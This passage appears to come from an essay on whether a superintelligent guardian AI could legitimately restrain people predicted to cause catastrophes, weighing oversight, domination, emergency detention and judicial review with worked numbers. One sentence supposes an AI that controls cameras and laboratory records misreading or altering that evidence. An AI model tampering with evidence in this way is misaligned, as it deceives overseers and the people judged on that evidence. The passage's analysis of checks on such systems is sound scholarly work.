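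Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. The COMPAS score in *Loomis* was of the first kind, and disclosing the formula would have solved the problem. But a judge does not always need to follow the reasoning that led to a suspect. If an AI indicates that a man has a dangerous virus in his freezer, investigators can open the freezer, even if no human could work out how the AI reached that conclusion. Rost's argument is therefore much stronger against restraining people for what they are predicted to do than for what they have already done. Even for past acts, investigators must collect the evidence themselves, because an AI that controls the cameras and the laboratory's records could misread or alter them.

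According to Rost, the most promising defence of rule by a superior AI comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Citizens must be able to judge the authority's record, though they need not understand its reasoning. This defence works very poorly for preventive restraint, because confinement hides false positives. A year without attacks might mean that the AI had stopped 800 of them or that nobody had planned any. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to fields in which people can judge the results, which seems to exclude long detention based on a forecast.

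A separate problem is that people could be unfree under the Sysop even if it hardly ever interfered with them. Rost relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Yudkowsky wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness", but on Pettit's view the Sysop's restraint would not make people free, because nobody could stop it if it began to meddle. Many people would accept this dependence in exchange for safety from nuclear attack, but they could not reverse that decision later.

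Rost considers the objection that his test is unfair because it judges a superhuman AI by democratic standards that assume human rulers. He replies that real institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission, get mixed results under the same conditions, so the test does not rule out everything. This only partly answers the objection, since all those institutions have human staff. A critic who cares only about results could reject the conditions about reasons and contestation altogether, but would still need some way to tell whether the results were good, and the same record would be missing.

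Having several AIs check each other is a partial remedy. Rost thinks such a system could help with resilience, and perhaps with non-domination. In a case about restraint, a rival AI could work for the advocate and challenge the forecast on equal terms. The judge might not understand either AI, but could still follow a simple rule of releasing the person whenever the two disagree. That rule would be a weak safeguard if both AIs had learned from the same data, because they could make the same mistakes.

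### The case for fewer and milder restraints

The comparison so far has been with an ideal court, but real courts restrain many people needlessly. The New York bail simulations suggested that a program could jail far fewer people with no more missed hearings. *Man and machine* notes that judges may draw on details of a case that such programs never receive, but a guardian AI that watched people constantly would probably receive more of those details than any judge.

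Better information could also allow milder restraints. Judges and ministers confine people partly because they cannot watch them all the time. If an AI could reliably detect the first step towards an attack, the state could leave a suspect at home and intervene only if he took that step. Bostrom suggests that tags might replace jail for people on a watch list. This would matter most to the hundred innocent people in his example, for whom a camera around the neck would be a serious intrusion but far better than a cell.

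This argument is strong for ordinary crime but weaker for catastrophes. Bail programs learn from many past cases, but nobody has records of people who destroyed cities with homemade weapons. An AI would have to generalise from lesser crimes or reason about how such an attack would work. It might do that very well, but nobody could measure its accuracy in advance. Even an accurate forecast of risk would not show how the person would respond to restraint, which might make a wrongly accused scientist dangerous.

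Cheap restraints can also spread to more people. Britain has used TPIMs sparingly, but Bostrom estimates that a government could monitor the entire world for less than 1% of global output if tagging cost about $140 per person per year. At that price, officials would have little reason to choose carefully whom to tag. Whether AI reduced the total amount of restraint would depend on whether the law required each new measure to replace a harsher one.

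### Restraint first and a hearing afterwards

A hearing takes time, and Bostrom warns that states might have only hours or days between discovering a vulnerability and needing to control it. Waiting for a judge while someone releases a virus would be unreasonable, so the obvious compromise is to restrain the suspect immediately and review the decision soon afterwards.

The law sometimes requires a hearing before the state acts against someone and sometimes allows review afterward. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City could not stop people's welfare payments before offering them a hearing. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) draws on the case to argue that safeguards come too late if they begin only after an algorithm has acted. But in *Goldberg*, poor people risked losing their means of living, and the city could wait.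 Police may arrest a suspect, and health officers may quarantine a traveller, before a judge has seen the evidence. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) uses civil commitment and quarantine as models for restraining dangerous AI systems, with temporary measures in an emergency followed by review and appeal. People restrained by a guardian AI should be entitled to at least the same protections.

A comparison of harms also supports brief emergency restraint. Holding 800,800 people for three days would take away about 2.4 million days of liberty. On the same assumption about murder, that loss is as harmful as about 165 deaths, a small fraction of a million. A three-day hold could therefore be justified even if the AI was fairly inaccurate, as long as the threat was real and immediate.

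Prompt review would be difficult to provide. If each hearing took a judge one day, a government would need about 267,000 judges to finish 800,800 hearings within three days. At the much lower error rate needed for the 75% standard, 1,067 people would need hearings, which about 360 judges could finish in the same time. Prompt review is therefore realistic only if the AI is very accurate or if earlier checks have cleared nearly everyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) holds that the officer with the legal power must make any decision affecting a person's rights, but recognises that AI agents act too fast and too often for an official to review each act. With too many cases, judges would probably sign orders without properly reviewing them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) describes safeguards weakening in this way in police use of AI, where they "survive in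 form but have lost their substance".

Bostrom's freedom officers would have an easier job, because they look at a clip and ask a question. At ten minutes each, about 17,000 officers could review 800,000 flags in an eight-hour day. A human could make the first check even if the error rate were high, provided most flags ended at that check.

The judge reviewing a restraint must also ask what investigators have found since it began. A judge who asks only whether the forecast was reasonable will almost always agree with it, as judges did with psychiatrists. Suppose an AI holds 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance of planning to destroy a city, so that 100 are real plotters. Police search everyone's homes, laboratories and computers, and find evidence of preparation for 95 of the plotters and something equally suspicious for 10 of the other 9,900 people.

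| | Evidence found | Nothing found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Others | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 105 | 9,895 | 10,000 |

About 90% of the 105 people with evidence against them are plotters, which is enough to meet almost any standard of proof, and prosecutors could charge many of them with a crime. Emergency restraint gave the state time to find this evidence, so it no longer had to rely on a forecast. Emergency restraint can't help in the same way when the state predicts that a man will turn violent in ten years, because there is no evidence to find yet.

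The other 9,895 cases are harder. Five of these people would still destroy a city, so each has about a 0.05% chance of doing so, and a judge who weighed that chance against a million deaths would never let any of them go. The emergency would become permanent. Rost notes that a Roman dictator's term ended after six months and that Cincinnatus resigned after about sixteen days in 458 BC, but that emergency powers since then have tended to expand and persist. Prompt review solves the problem only if the law requires release when the search finds nothing, despite the remaining risk. The state could reduce that risk by barring those people from certain laboratories and materials for a few months, but it would have to accept the rest.
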